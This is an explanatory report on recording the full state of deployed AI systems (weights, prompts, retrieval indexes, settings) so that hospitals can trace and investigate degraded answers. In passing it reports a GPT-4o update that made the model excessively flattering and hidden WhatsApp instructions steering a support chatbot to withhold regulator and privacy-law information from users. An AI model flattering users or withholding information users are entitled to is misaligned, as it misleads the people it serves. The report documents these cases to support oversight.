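The problems did not affect developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API. A log with only the model's name would have mixed unaffected answers with degraded ones. To separate them, the log would have had to include the product and its version, since version 2.1.101 of Claude Code fixed the caching bug.

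In October 2025, while investigating complaints about Codex, OpenAI changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had processed it. The engineers also found that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and removed it. A sampling bug that made answers switch languages mid-sentence had affected less than 0.25% of sessions. OpenAI also removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn parts of the software on or off, often for only some users. Sixty independent switches allow more than a billion billion combinations, so two Codex users may well have been using different systems.

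OpenAI found no single large cause of the complaints, but it missed a fault that johnzfitch (2026), in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, traced to a release of 1 October 2025. johnzfitch reported the fault in January 2026, more than two months after OpenAI published its findings. It was in the part of Codex that runs on users' own computers, which outsiders can inspect because its code is public. They could not have inspected OpenAI's servers in the same way.

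### WhatsApp's hidden instructions

Outsiders rarely see the instructions that a company gives its chatbot. In October 2026, Redact, a company that sells data-deletion software, found some that WhatsApp's website had accidentally exposed. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) describes how Redact read all 545 pages linked from WhatsApp's help centre and found that 80 of them contained a total of 102 blocks of text that browsers received but never displayed.

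Most of the blocks were harmless. One, for users who can't delete their accounts because they have lost their phone or number, told the AI to explain how long they must wait for automatic deletion, which can be up to a year, and not to recommend contacting a data protection regulator. WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe tells users that they can complain to one. Another block told the AI not to refer to privacy laws after a user had mentioned a lawyer, even if the user brought up those laws. Users whose answers were shaped by these instructions would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

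WhatsApp told the magazine WIRED that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot and that a bug had made them appear in the pages. All 102 notes disappeared from the pages between 15 and 18 October, but the chatbot may still receive them. Anyone can confirm the wording from copies in the Internet Archive, but the copies don't show when the chatbot began to receive the instructions, how many conversations they affected, or whether it followed them. WhatsApp would need event records to answer those questions.

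Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*, reports that the notes were near a page element whose name contained "LLMInclude". This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the chatbot received each note along with the text of its help page. If so, the instructions were part of the retrieval corpus, and a log of the system prompt alone would not have included them.

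### What each side can record

A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can record everything in this table. If it uses a provider's service, it can record the items in the right-hand column only if the provider shares that information.

| Part | What the deployer can record | What only the provider knows |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Its own instructions and tool descriptions | Text that the provider adds, and the chat template |
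| Settings | The values it sends | The defaults in force, and how the servers apply each value |
| Filters | Its own filters, and the reason an output stopped | The provider's rules and thresholds |
| Caching | Whether it asked for caching | What the servers stored, reused or dropped |
| Routing | The service, region and request ID | The server, engine and chip that handled the request |

The deployer can shorten the provider's column by sending settings explicitly wherever the service accepts them. GPT-5.5, for example, has five levels of reasoning effort and uses medium unless the customer chooses another, according to anintent's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5 With Agentic Computing Focus* (2026). A hospital that always sends "medium" has the value in its log, and a later change to the default won't affect its requests. The request ID is also worth saving, even though the hospital can't interpret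 it, because the provider may be able to use it to look up which server handled the request.

### Model names and fingerprints

A fixed model name identifies only the weights. Anthropic documents that snapshots of a Claude model with the same date are identical on every cloud platform. Yet in 2025 the routing fault affected up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in an hour on Anthropic's service, at most 0.18% on Amazon's, and less than 0.0004% on Google's. A hospital should therefore record both the model's name and the platform it sent each request to.

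Some providers return a configuration fingerprint, a short code that represents the state of the system behind the model. Microsoft recommends using it to watch for changes that could make outputs differ even when the customer sends the same seed, a number that makes random choices repeatable, but promises only a "best effort" at repeating an output. xAI's documentation, as copied in Apidog's *Fingerprint*, says every response from its API includes a fingerprint. Glama's *System Fingerprint* lists model parameters, server settings and infrastructure among the things that change the fingerprint.

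A fingerprint takes almost no space, and a hospital should save every one it receives. If the fingerprint changes on the day that answers get worse, the hospital has a good reason to contact the provider. But the fingerprint doesn't identify what changed, and the hospital can't recompute it to check that it covers everything. Schmalbach also notes that the field is optional and can be empty depending on the provider, model or service. Customers complained of empty values in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Lack of determinisim even with temp 0 and fixed seed*.

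Even a complete fingerprint would have helped only partly with Anthropic's compiler bug. It should have changed when the new code went live, but it would have been the same for requests that failed and requests that worked.

Anthropic also offers checks for changes on the customer's side. A test feature, available since May 2026, reports why a cached prompt no longer matches the one from the previous turn. Claude Fable 5.2 also applies a "prefix check" that can return an error after a customer's code edits the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. These checks could alert a hospital to an accidental change in its own prompt, such as an edited tool description, but they don't detect changes on Anthropic's servers.

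### Asking the same questions every day

A deployer can also look for changes by asking the same set of questions every day and comparing the answers. This needs no cooperation from the provider, and it can quickly reveal a large change even if no name or fingerprint has changed.

Small changes are much harder to detect. Suppose the hospital asks 100 questions a day, and the assistant has a 90% chance of answering each one correctly. The standard deviation of the daily score, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is

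√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

or three percentage points. A lasting drop from 90% to 87% would therefore look like an ordinary bad day. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the hospital would need roughly 1,800 answers from before the change and as many from after it, or about 18 days of testing on each side. Anthropic's length limits, which lowered one test result by 3%, were in force for four days. The chance variation is smaller if the assistant gets some questions right every time, but such questions may also be too easy to reveal a problem.

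A daily test can also miss rare faults. If a router sends 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers and routes each one independently, there is a 45% chance that none of the day's 100 questions will reach those servers. With sticky routing, a test that runs as one session could go entirely to the right servers or entirely to the wrong ones.

Test questions also have to resemble real use. Short questions in new sessions would not have revealed the caching bug in Claude Code, which affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Questions sent directly to the API would not have revealed any of the three 2026 faults. A hospital whose staff return to the same conversation throughout a shift should include some long, interrupted conversations in its tests.

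It helps to ask each question twice, once through the full assistant and once directly to the model with a fixed prompt and no retrieval. If both sets of answers get worse on the same day, a change on the provider's side is the more likely cause. If only the assistant's answers get worse, the hospital should first check its own prompt, index and software. It should save the full answers along with the scores.

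## Why the whole system needs one version, and what the record contains

If a hospital's daily test shows that answers got worse on Tuesday, someone has to find out what was running on Monday and what was running on Tuesday. The model, the prompt, the index and the settings may each have their own version history. The case for also giving them one shared version rests on four premises:

1. An answer depends on the weights and the surrounding state together.
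2. The state changes separately from the weights.
3. Later questions concern the system as it stood at a particular moment.
4. People often can't recover that state unless someone recorded it at the time.

If all four are true, a log has to tie each answer to the exact combination of weights and state that produced it.

### Testing the premises

Lewis and colleagues showed that the state matters by swapping Wikipedia indexes. "Together" is a stronger claim, because it means that the effect of changing the state depends on the weights. Wen and colleagues' adapter tests support this claim, because the same method worked far better on one model than on another. So a hospital that has tested W1 with K1 and W2 with K2 has tested every part, but it still doesn't know how W1 behaves with K2.

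The second premise clearly holds for assistants built on language models. None of the three changes that made Claude Code worse in 2026 changed the weights, and a pharmacist can change an index at any time. The premise matters less for simple predictive models. One model in the MedLog pilots predicts missed appointments from 22 inputs and searches no documents, so its version number covers most of what determines its output. But an engineer could still change how software fills in those inputs without changing the version number.

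*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) illustrates the third premise with two invented investigations. In the first, a bank's chatbot has recommended an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank needs to know which model, prompt templates and sampling settings were in use when the customer asked. In the second, a health system finds a cluster of patients whose follow-up after abnormal test results came late, and an AI assistant had drafted many of their visit notes. This investigation covers several months, so the premise needs a small correction to allow for questions about a period rather than a moment. To compare notes from before and after a change, though, investigators still have to establish what produced each note.

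The fourth premise is the most open to doubt. Ojewale and colleagues point out that the relevant details are often scattered across experiment trackers, deployment logs, configuration files and email threads. A patient investigator may still be able to piece them together. An old prompt may survive in a code repository, and anyone can download public weights again. Ojewale and colleagues give no figures for how often reconstruction fails. It seems safe to say that recovery is unreliable and that nobody knows in advance which part will be missing.

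The four premises don't strictly require a single identifier, because the log could list every component's version in every entry. A hash of the manifest identifies the same versions in less space. The appointment model produced 2,914,264 records in its pilot. Adding a three-kilobyte list to each would take about 8.7 gigabytes, compared with 93 megabytes for a 32-byte hash. Storing 8.7 gigabytes costs little, so the more important advantage is that staff can group answers by hash and see immediately which ones came from the same state, without having to decide which components to compare.

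### A benchmark that recorded its data but not its models

A manifest that omits one component can undermine a comparison even if it records everything else. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (Alam, 2026) describes a benchmark of 470 questions about venture-financing documents. Alam put each question to 12 model configurations 20 times to measure how often a model's answers differ. The manifests fixed the documents by content hash, the number of runs, and the temperature, but not the build of each model.

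The omission mattered when Alam ran a follow-up experiment. The benchmark gives models an excerpt from each document, and some excerpts lacked the evidence for the answer. For 10 such questions, Alam chose a new excerpt that contained the evidence and asked the question again. The share of cases with inconsistent answers fell from 26.7% to 20.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

This comparison makes sense only if the models were the same both times. Two of them had run on a local computer and were no longer installed by the time of the follow-up. Alam downloaded them again, but a local model's label can later refer to different files, so the new copies might have had different weights. To check, Alam reran the original excerpts and found that the most common answers differed from the stored ones by no more than chance would explain. Alam acknowledges that this shows the copies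 behaved alike on those questions but doesn't prove that their weights were identical. A hash of the original model files would have let Alam check that directly.

The two local models probably had a large influence on the result. They gave inconsistent answers to 31% and 38% of the benchmark's questions, compared with 1% to 7% for the other ten. Those ten ran on outside services, so Alam recorded the provider and model ID for each and accepted the risk that a provider had substituted a different model without saying so. A hospital makes the opposite mistake if it logs its model's name but not its index. The index can then change without any record, which also makes comparisons over time unreliable.

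### Why logging the retrieved passages is not enough

If a hospital saves the passages that its model received, they are often the best evidence available, since they can show whether a wrong dose came from a document or from the model. They are much less useful when the problem is something missing from the answer, so saving them doesn't replace versioning the whole system.

Suppose the assistant omits the warning about kidney impairment, and the log shows three accurate passages about vancomycin. At least four faults would produce that log.

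| What went wrong | What would fix it |
|---|---|
| The corpus never contained the warning | Add the document |
| The corpus contained it, but the index did not | Rebuild the index |
| The passage ranked fourth | Retrieve more passages, or rerank them |
| A search filter excluded it | Correct the filter |

Alam had to separate faults of this kind in the benchmark, where the excerpts for 17 questions lacked the evidence. Alam checked the full documents and found the supporting quotation elsewhere in the document for 10 questions, but nowhere in it for three. The other four involved calculated answers. A better excerpt could supply the evidence for the 10 but not for the three, and nobody could have distinguished the two groups from the excerpts alone.

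The hospital could improve its log by saving the identifiers and scores of the best 50 passages instead of only the three that the model received. This would take little storage and would reveal a passage that ranked fourth. It would not show whether a missing warning was absent from the corpus or only from the index.

The longer list also wouldn't let anyone test a remedy properly. To find out whether retrieving a fourth passage does more good than harm, the hospital has to rerun many questions on the same index, with the same embedding model and settings.

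### Why separate timestamped logs are not enough

An investigator can use each component's dated history, instead of one version for the whole system, to look up what was in force at the time of an answer if the hospital has one server and every change takes effect at once. Many systems have several servers or changes that take effect gradually, so the dates alone may not be enough.

Suppose the hospital replaces index K2 with K3 and prompt P1 with P2 on the same afternoon in May. Its four servers load the new index one at a time between 2:00 and 2:40 p.m., and the new prompt goes to a tenth of users first. A doctor who asks a question at 2:20 could get an answer from any of four combinations: P1 with K2, P1 with K3, P2 with K2, or P2 with K3. Even if the index and prompt histories are both accurate, the time of the answer doesn't show which combination produced it. With n such changes under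 way at once, there would be 2ⁿ possible combinations.

In the banking example from Ojewale and colleagues, the bank releases its chatbot to only some web and mobile users. If the log records only that a new version went to 10% of customers, nobody can tell from it whether the customer who complained was one of them.

Caches cause a different error. If the software saves answers to common questions, a doctor might receive an answer at 3:00 that the assistant generated at 1:55, before either change. The timestamp on the doctor's screen would point to P2 and K3, although the assistant used neither to generate the answer.

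A long task can use two states. An agent might search K2 at 2:12 and K3 at 2:31, then write one answer from both sets of results. The log should therefore record the state at every model call and search, not once per answer. Alternatively, the software can keep the state fixed until the task ends, as the Oak Ridge crystallography assistant does with its manuals.

Separate logs can be enough if they record which server handled each request, which version of the prompt the user had been assigned, whether the answer came from a cache, and what each server had loaded. But somebody has to combine these details afterwards to identify the combination of versions in use, and one missing log can make that impossible. It is simpler for the server to attach the manifest's hash when it handles the request. The server should compute that hash from the files it has actually loaded, because a hash copied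 from a central settings page would show only what engineers meant to be running, which may differ from what is running if an update has failed on one machine.

### What MedLog records

MedLog gives a hospital somewhere to put this hash. Each call to a model creates a record with nine fields.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Header | Event identifier, times, server, MedLog version, and optional links to other calls in the same task |
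| Model instance | Model and version, references to the model card and data sheet, and test-time edits |
| User identity | The person or software that made the request |
| Target identity | The patient, insurance claim or other subject of the output, if there is one |
| Inputs | Data, prompts, instructions and relevant "environmental variables" |
| Internal artifacts | Retrieved text, reasoning, confidence estimates, agents' interactions and memory snapshots |
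| Outputs | What the patient or clinician saw |
| Outcomes | What happened next, such as whether the patient received the suggested treatment |
| User feedback | Ratings and comments |

The software builds the record from a series of messages. When a call begins, it sends the first five fields. It sends artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback later, in separate messages that cite the event's identifier. A record therefore exists even if the model fails before it answers, and a hospital can add a patient's outcome months later. In the Zitnik Lab's early specification, each kind of message has its own write-once address, so software can add to a record but can't overwrite an earlier message.

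The record splits details of the system's state among three of its nine fields. The prompt goes in Inputs. Retrieved passages and memory snapshots go in Internal artifacts. The model's version and any test-time edits go in Model instance. If the model has no data sheet, the databases searched for retrieval go there too. Noori and colleagues do not name sampling settings, though "environmental variables" could include them.

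This arrangement makes the protocol's two gaps more serious. Because the protocol doesn't define "test-time edits", one hospital could record a new prompt in Model instance while another records it only in Inputs. If a hospital leaves out K1 because its model has a data sheet, the retrieved text will still be in Internal artifacts, but without the index it came from.

Noori and colleagues intend the memory snapshots to let people reconstruct "the model's configuration at the moment of use", which is nearly the purpose of a manifest. However, hospitals can choose how much detail to keep in Internal artifacts, and might keep it for only a sample of events. Where resources are limited, Noori and colleagues also allow a minimal record containing only Header, Model instance and Outputs, which omits the prompt and the retrieved passages. The manifest's hash therefore belongs in Model instance,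 the only field about the system that every version of the record keeps. MedLog could define test-time edits to include changes to the surrounding state, and could require this hash whether or not a data sheet exists.

### The four pilots

Hospitals in four cities have tested MedLog, with very different volumes of data.

| Place | What the model did | Period and patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
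| Bern | Predicted circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care | 3 months, 212 patients | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Predicted worsening tetanus from a wearable sensor | 15 patients | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Answered questions for reports on sepsis care | 3 months, 48 patients | 3,766 |
| New York | Predicted missed appointments | 8 months, 791,319 patients | 2,914,264 |

The Bern system made a new prediction for each patient every five minutes, so it produced more than 1,000 records per patient, while the New York system produced fewer than four.

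Only the San Diego system used a language model or retrieval, and it searched patients' own notes, which count as inputs. So none of the pilots tested whether MedLog can track changes to a shared collection such as K1. Noori and colleagues also don't report that any of the four pilots logged a test-time modification. The New York records all come from the period in 2025 when version 2 of the appointment model was in use, so they can't include a switch to another version. In Bern, the team used its log to design a rule for withholding some early alarms. That rule would be a modification, but the published account doesn't show how MedLog would record it.

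The Bern system shows why such changes need recording. In 2024, before the pilot, the hospital moved to a new data management system, so the team had to revise how software matched the hospital's data to the models' inputs. The team tested the models on data from the new system and ran them silently for a short time before staff saw any alerts. The revised matching is part of the system's state because it changed how the same patient's data became a prediction. A log that began after the move and named only the models would omit this change.

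The pilots show that logging works at scale and can reveal problems that earlier tests missed. In Bern, Noori and colleagues looked at patients who were within eight hours of circulatory failure. The average risk score fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the latest blood lactate result got older. A doctor could have found the falling score reassuring even though the data were out of date. Analysts could find this pattern from inputs and outputs alone, but they would have had more trouble if the model had changed halfway through, because the change could have caused the drop in scores.

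Zitnik Lab's announcement of the protocol, *MedLog* (2026), describes it as "validated" in the four pilots. That description is reasonable for logging individual predictions, but not for identifying a past state of a system with many changing parts, which no pilot attempted. Noori and colleagues say that future work should demonstrate MedLog with generative and agentic systems.

### How other formats handle the corpus, prompt and settings

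Several other formats could supply what MedLog lacks. The audit trail proposed by Ojewale and colleagues is the closest to a change ledger. It versions prompts, retrieval indexes, tool descriptions and safety policies. The software logs a ServingConfigChanged event when someone changes the configuration of a running system, and a RolloutChanged event when someone changes which users receive a version. Approvals and exceptions go into the same log, so an investigator can see who allowed a change as well as what it was.

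Each entry also contains a hash that depends on the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the content of entry i, and H is the hash function. If someone alters entry 12, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 13. But a person who controls the whole file could alter entry 12 and recalculate every later hash, or delete the last few entries, without causing a mismatch. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding digital signatures or lodging hashes with an outside timestamping service, which would make either change much harder to hide.

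Every entry has fields for the model, dataset and deployment, but the index and the prompt go in a free-form "details" field. Two hospitals could therefore describe the same change differently unless they agreed on a format. The proposal includes a small open-source program as a demonstration, but no evidence from a working bank or hospital.

MLflow, an open-source tool for managing AI development, gives a whole application one version. According to MLflow's *Version Tracking for LLM Applications and AI Agents*, this version covers references to code, configurations and dependencies, and MLflow automatically links each logged call to it. Databricks' *Track prompt versions alongside application versions* adds that MLflow tracks which stored prompts the application uses.

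However, MLflow ties the version to the code, creating a new one when a developer switches to another branch, saves a change or leaves a change unsaved. A pharmacist who rebuilds the index does none of these things, so answers from K1 and K2 could appear under the same application version. MLflow's *Version tracking*, a page for an older release, lists data among the parts of an AI application but describes the version as capturing code and configurations. A hospital could work around this by having software write the index's hash to a configuration file and save that file with the code after every rebuild.

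The tool can also record a model name that doesn't identify the exact weights. MLflow's sample code calls "gpt-4o-mini" without a date, so the weights behind that name might change while the recorded version stays the same.

OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for recording what software does. Its conventions for AI describe individual calls, so they are more like event records than manifests. Its *Gen AI* document defines entries for the search query, the system instructions, and the retrieved documents with their scores. An identifier such as "doc_123" shows which document the search returned, but not which version of its text. In spring 2026, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* still had the status "Development", so hospitals should expect the format to change.

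PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, is a general vocabulary for describing where data came from in terms of entities, activities and agents. Noori and colleagues suggest treating a MedLog record as an entity, a call to a model as an activity, and the model and its user as agents. In PROV, a hospital could describe each manifest as another entity that the call used, but the standard doesn't specify what the manifest should contain.

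An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software in a product, usually as of its release. If a hospital added its prompt, index and settings to the list, and issued a new version whenever one of them changed, the bill of materials would be equivalent to a manifest.

| Format | Retrieval corpus | Prompt | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedLog | Retrieved text, and database names if there is no data sheet | Yes | Not named |
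| Audit trail | Version of the index | Yes | Yes |
| MLflow | Only if the team adds it | Yes | Yes |
| OpenTelemetry | Retrieved documents and scores | Yes | Those sent with the call |
| PROV | Only if the user describes it | Only if the user describes it | Only if the user describes it |
| AI bill of materials | Only if listed | Only if listed | Only if listed |

These formats can work together. A hospital could use MedLog for its event records and an audit trail for its ledger, and OpenTelemetry could carry the messages between machines, as Noori and colleagues suggest. The hospital would still have to design the manifest that connects them.

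### A worked record for the hospital assistant

Suppose the hospital runs W1 on its own computers and can hash every component. On 10 March a pharmacist adds the sheet on infusing vancomycin, which turns K1 into K2. The two manifests look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters.

| Component | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | W1, 4f0c | W1, 4f0c |
| Inference engine and chat template | 92d7 | 92d7 |
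| System prompt | P1, a83d | P1, a83d |
| Index | K1, 19be | K2, e657 |
| Embedding model | 70d2 | 70d2 |
| Search settings | 3 passages, no reranking | 3 passages, no reranking |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.2, limit of 400 tokens | Temperature 0.2, limit of 400 tokens |
| Filters and tools | c5a9 | c5a9 |
| **Hash of the manifest** | **7c1e** | **b94a** |

The software has to list the components in a fixed order and format before hashing them, because the same list in a different order would produce a different hash. One doctor's saved preferences affect only that doctor's answers, so their hash should go in the event record rather than this shared manifest. If the hospital used an outside provider, the event record should also include any configuration fingerprint returned with the answer.

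The ledger explains the difference between the two manifests.

| Ledger entry | |
|---|---|
| Time | 10 March, 2:05 p.m. |
| Change | Index K1 (19be) replaced with K2 (e657) |
| Manifest | From 7c1e to b94a |
| Made by | Pharmacist's account |
| Approved by | Second pharmacist's account |
| Reason | Add guidance on how fast to infuse vancomycin |
| Tests | 40 dosing questions, all passed |
| Hash of previous entry | 03fa |

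The next morning a doctor asks for the starting dose of vancomycin. MedLog's nine fields might contain the following.

| Event record | |
|---|---|
| Header | Event 58213, 11 March, 9:12 a.m., server 2 |
| Model instance | W1, manifest b94a |
| User identity | Doctor's staff number |
| Target identity | Patient's record number |
| Inputs | The question and the full assembled prompt |
| Internal artifacts | Three passages, each with a hash of its text, scoring 0.82, 0.80 and 0.79 |
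| Outputs | The standard dose, without a warning about kidneys |
| Outcomes | Dose given (added that afternoon) |
| User feedback | None |

The event record doesn't have to describe the index, because a reader can use the hash b94a to find the manifest, and the manifest to find K2. The reader can then find the pharmacist's reason for the change in the ledger. This works only if the hospital has kept both the manifest and K2.

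The record should also identify passages by hash, not by a naming scheme. Alam's audit at first looked up each document by its question's identifier, but the documents were stored under a different scheme. The software never opened the document for 150 of the 470 questions and skipped the check without reporting an error.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a working tool that pairs manifests with event records in this way. The tool uses language models to help engineers find hazards in machines and software. For each run, it writes a manifest with its code version, the model's name, the temperature, the random seed, and hashes of the description of the system under study and of the tool's governing instructions. It also logs every model call, with the time, the settings, and hashes of the prompt and response. If someone edits the governing instructions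 between two runs, the manifests will differ.

By default, the tool stores only hashes of prompts and responses, which limits how much sensitive text it keeps. An engineer can use a hash to confirm that a saved copy of a prompt or response matches the original, but can't recover the text from the hash. A hospital that followed this default might be unable to find out what answer the model gave if it hadn't saved a copy.

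### Why a hospital can sample events but not changes

A busy hospital may not want to keep millions of full event records. Noori and colleagues allow it to log everything during a pilot or after a major update, then keep only a sample. The hospital can still use a random sample to make estimates about all its events. If the assistant makes 1,000 errors in a year and the hospital keeps a random 5% of its records, it can expect the sample to include about 50 errors, enough to estimate the error rate and look for patterns.

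Gaps in the ledger do much more damage, because each entry builds on the ones before it. Suppose an investigator starts from a known state and applies 40 later changes to find out what was running in June. If each entry independently has a 95% chance of being in the ledger, the chance that all 40 are there is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

or 13%. Even if each entry has a 99% chance, the investigator has only a 67% chance of having them all. One missing entry can also make every later reconstruction wrong, whereas a missing event record removes information about only one event.

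Complete manifests reduce this risk. If an event record points to manifest b94a, the investigator can read the full state from that manifest without applying any changes in order. If a ledger entry is missing, the hospital loses only the record of who made the change and why. But the hospital has to keep every manifest, because the investigator can't look up the state for an event record whose manifest is missing. Keeping them all is easy, since 40 changes a year produce about 40 short lists.

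Sampling also depends on a complete ledger. A hospital that plans to log everything after major updates has to know when they happen. If a provider changes a filter without announcing it, the hospital will keep only a sample when full records would be most useful.

Even with a perfect ledger, a sample may not include the one answer that harmed a patient. A sensible compromise is to keep a short entry for every event, with its identifier, the time, the server and the manifest's hash, and to save the prompts, passages and reasoning for only some events. At 100 bytes each, short entries for all 2.9 million predictions in the New York pilot would take about 290 megabytes. The hospital could then identify the system behind any answer, although it might not have the text the model received.

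## Finding the cause of an incident

The manifest's hash in an event record identifies the system that produced an answer, but not what made the answer wrong. To find the cause, an investigator can rerun the request on the same system, then undo recent changes one at a time and see which reversal makes the error less frequent. Guan and colleagues compare fixing a degraded model without knowing the cause to treating a patient without a diagnosis. For example, a hospital might blame its model for an error caused by a passage missing from the search results, then pay for a new model and keep the same index.

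### The method

1. Establish when the system generated the answer, which may be earlier than when someone read it.
2. Reconstruct the state from the manifest, and run the request on it many times to see how often the error recurs.
3. List every change between the last time the system was known to work and the time of the answer.
4. Put one component back to its earlier version, leave the rest alone, and run the request the same number of times.
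5. Compare how often the error occurs in each state.

The investigator should decide what counts as an error before reading the new answers, and whoever judges the answers shouldn't know which state produced them. Each replay should start from the doctor's question and search the index again, because reusing the saved passages would hide any change to the index. It should run on a separate copy of the system so that it can't write to the live assistant's memory or send an order to the pharmacy.

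### A worked incident

In an invented case, the hospital uses W1 through a provider's service. On Monday a pharmacist adds the sheet on infusing vancomycin, changing K1 to K2. On Wednesday an engineer replaces prompt P1 with P2, and on Thursday the provider lowers its default reasoning effort. On Friday a doctor asks for the starting dose of vancomycin without mentioning that the patient has impaired kidneys. The assistant gives the standard dose with no warning about kidneys, and the patient receives it.

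Thursday's change looks most suspicious because it came last, and Monday's looks least suspicious because it only added an accurate document. The investigator runs the question 100 times in each of three states and counts an answer as an error if it gives the standard dose without the warning.

| State | Index | Prompt | Provider's default | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday's state | K2 | P2 | New | 18 of 100 |
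| Old prompt restored | K2 | P1 | New | 17 of 100 |
| Old index restored | K1 | P2 | New | 1 of 100 |

In the other 82 replays of Friday's state, the model added a warning from what it had learned in training.

The new index is clearly a cause. If K1 and K2 had the same true error rate, a gap as wide as 18 to 1 would occur less than once in 10,000 such experiments. The effect of the new prompt is less certain. Restoring P1 removed one error, but with 100 replays in each state, the new prompt's true effect could be anywhere from a decrease of about 10 percentage points in the error rate to an increase of about 12. Most of the errors remain without P2, but the replays don't rule out that P2 is harmful.

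They show even less about the provider's default, because all three states used the new one. K2 might have done no harm until Thursday. If the provider still accepts the old effort level as an explicit setting, the investigator can replay the question with it. Otherwise, the event records from Tuesday and Wednesday morning may help, because K2 was running with the old prompt and the old default at that time.

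The rates also indicate how likely it is that K2 caused this particular error. If r₁ is the error rate with K2 and r₀ the rate with K1, the share of errors that K1 would have avoided is at least

(r₁ − r₀) / r₁ = (0.18 − 0.01) / 0.18 ≈ 0.94

or 94%, if the measured rates are accurate. That is strong evidence but not proof, because the assistant occasionally left out the warning with K1 too.

A rebuild can change many things in the index at once, so the investigator still needs to find which change caused the errors. The investigator can remove only the infusion sheet from K2 and run the replays again. If the error rate falls to about 1%, the sheet had pushed the kidney passage out of the top three. The same replays can test a remedy, such as retrieving four passages.

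Replay shows why the system gave its answer, but not everything that led to the dose. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) separates an AI system's output from what the clinician does with it and what then happens to the patient. The hospital would still need to ask why nobody checked the patient's kidney function before giving the drug.

### Does random variation make replay worthless?

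A language model can give different answers to the same question, so one could object that running it again proves nothing. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, repeatedly asked eight models to list the rules and conditions in a set of prompts. For 92 of 127 model-prompt pairs, identical calls did not all return the same list, even though most of the items were already marked and the model only had to copy them.

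Setting the temperature to zero doesn't reliably make replays consistent. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) used a Llama model at temperature zero to review suspicious texts. In 23 of 360 groups of identical texts, the model gave different verdicts. An investigator who lowered the temperature to get steadier replays would also be testing a different system from the one the doctor used.

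The objection is a good reason not to rely on a single replay. One replay of Friday's state has an 82% chance of including the warning, which would suggest that nothing was wrong. If the investigator ran each state once, there would be a 15% chance (0.18 × 0.83) of an error with P2 and none with P1, which would make the prompt look like the cause when it wasn't. The investigator would need 16 replays of Friday's state to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

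But the method still works when answers vary between runs, because the manifest identifies the state without any replay and the replay compares error rates. These rates can differ clearly even when individual answers are unpredictable, just as a drug trial can show that a treatment works without predicting which patients will recover. Replay reveals large differences more easily than small ones. The same was true in Sarkar's study, where the least consistent model stayed in last place in 99% of random resamples of the prompts, while the top two models kept their places in only 68%. The data were therefore enough to identify the worst model but not the best.

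Comparing rates can also reveal a malfunction that a single case would not. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a device that reports an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. That one result doesn't show whether the device malfunctioned. But if it reports 80% for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is probably wrong with it.

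Like a daily test, a set of 100 replays can miss a rare error, or a fault that depends on how busy the servers were, such as Anthropic's compiler bug. A provider could also change the model during the investigation, and Sarkar points out that a silent revision under an unchanged name would look the same as random variation. The investigator can reduce this risk by alternating replays between states K1 and K2 instead of finishing one set before starting the other. A change halfway through would then affect both sets about equally.

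### When changes interact

Restoring one component at a time can mislead an investigator if two changes interact. Suppose P1 had included an instruction to mention kidney function in every answer about dosing, and the engineer had removed that line from P2. The error rates might then look like this.

| | Prompt P1 | Prompt P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Index K1 | 1% | 1% |
| Index K2 | 2% | 18% |

Either the passage or the instruction is enough to produce the warning almost every time, so the error becomes common only when both are missing. Starting from Friday's state, an investigator who restored only the index would see the error nearly disappear and blame the pharmacist, while one who restored only the prompt would blame the engineer. Testing all four combinations shows that P2 raises the error rate by 16 percentage points with K2 and not at all with K1, so the two changes together caused the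 error.

The opposite case is easier to miss. If either change alone were enough to raise the error rate to 18%, undoing one at a time would not lower it, and the investigator might rule out both changes and blame the weights. Only undoing both together would bring the rate down.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites OpenAI's explanation that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. Those changes were to the model's training, but a hospital that tests a new retrieval index and a new prompt separately could also miss a problem that appears only when the two are combined.

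Three changes produce eight combinations, which a hospital could test with 800 replays, 100 for each combination. Ten changes produce 1,024 combinations, or more than 100,000 replays, so the investigator needs a faster method. A good first step is to restore everything to the last state known to work. If the error rate falls, the investigator can test the state halfway through the list of changes, then keep halving the part that must contain the cause. This takes about six tests for 40 changes, provided that the error appeared at one point and stayed. The search identifies the change that set off the error, but the investigator still has to check whether that change caused the error only in combination with an earlier one.

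If undoing all the recorded changes makes no difference, the cause probably lies elsewhere. Guan and colleagues describe a model for pneumonia risk that performed worse at a new hospital. Researchers traced the problem to differences in which patients the hospitals admitted to intensive care. In such a case, the investigator should check the hospital's separate list of changes in patients, equipment and policy.

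### What each missing record costs

The investigation of Friday's error depends on several records, and losing any one of them removes a different conclusion.

| Missing record | What the investigator can no longer establish |
|---|---|
| Time of the answer | Which changes came before it |
| Manifest hash | Whether the server was really using K2 and P2 |
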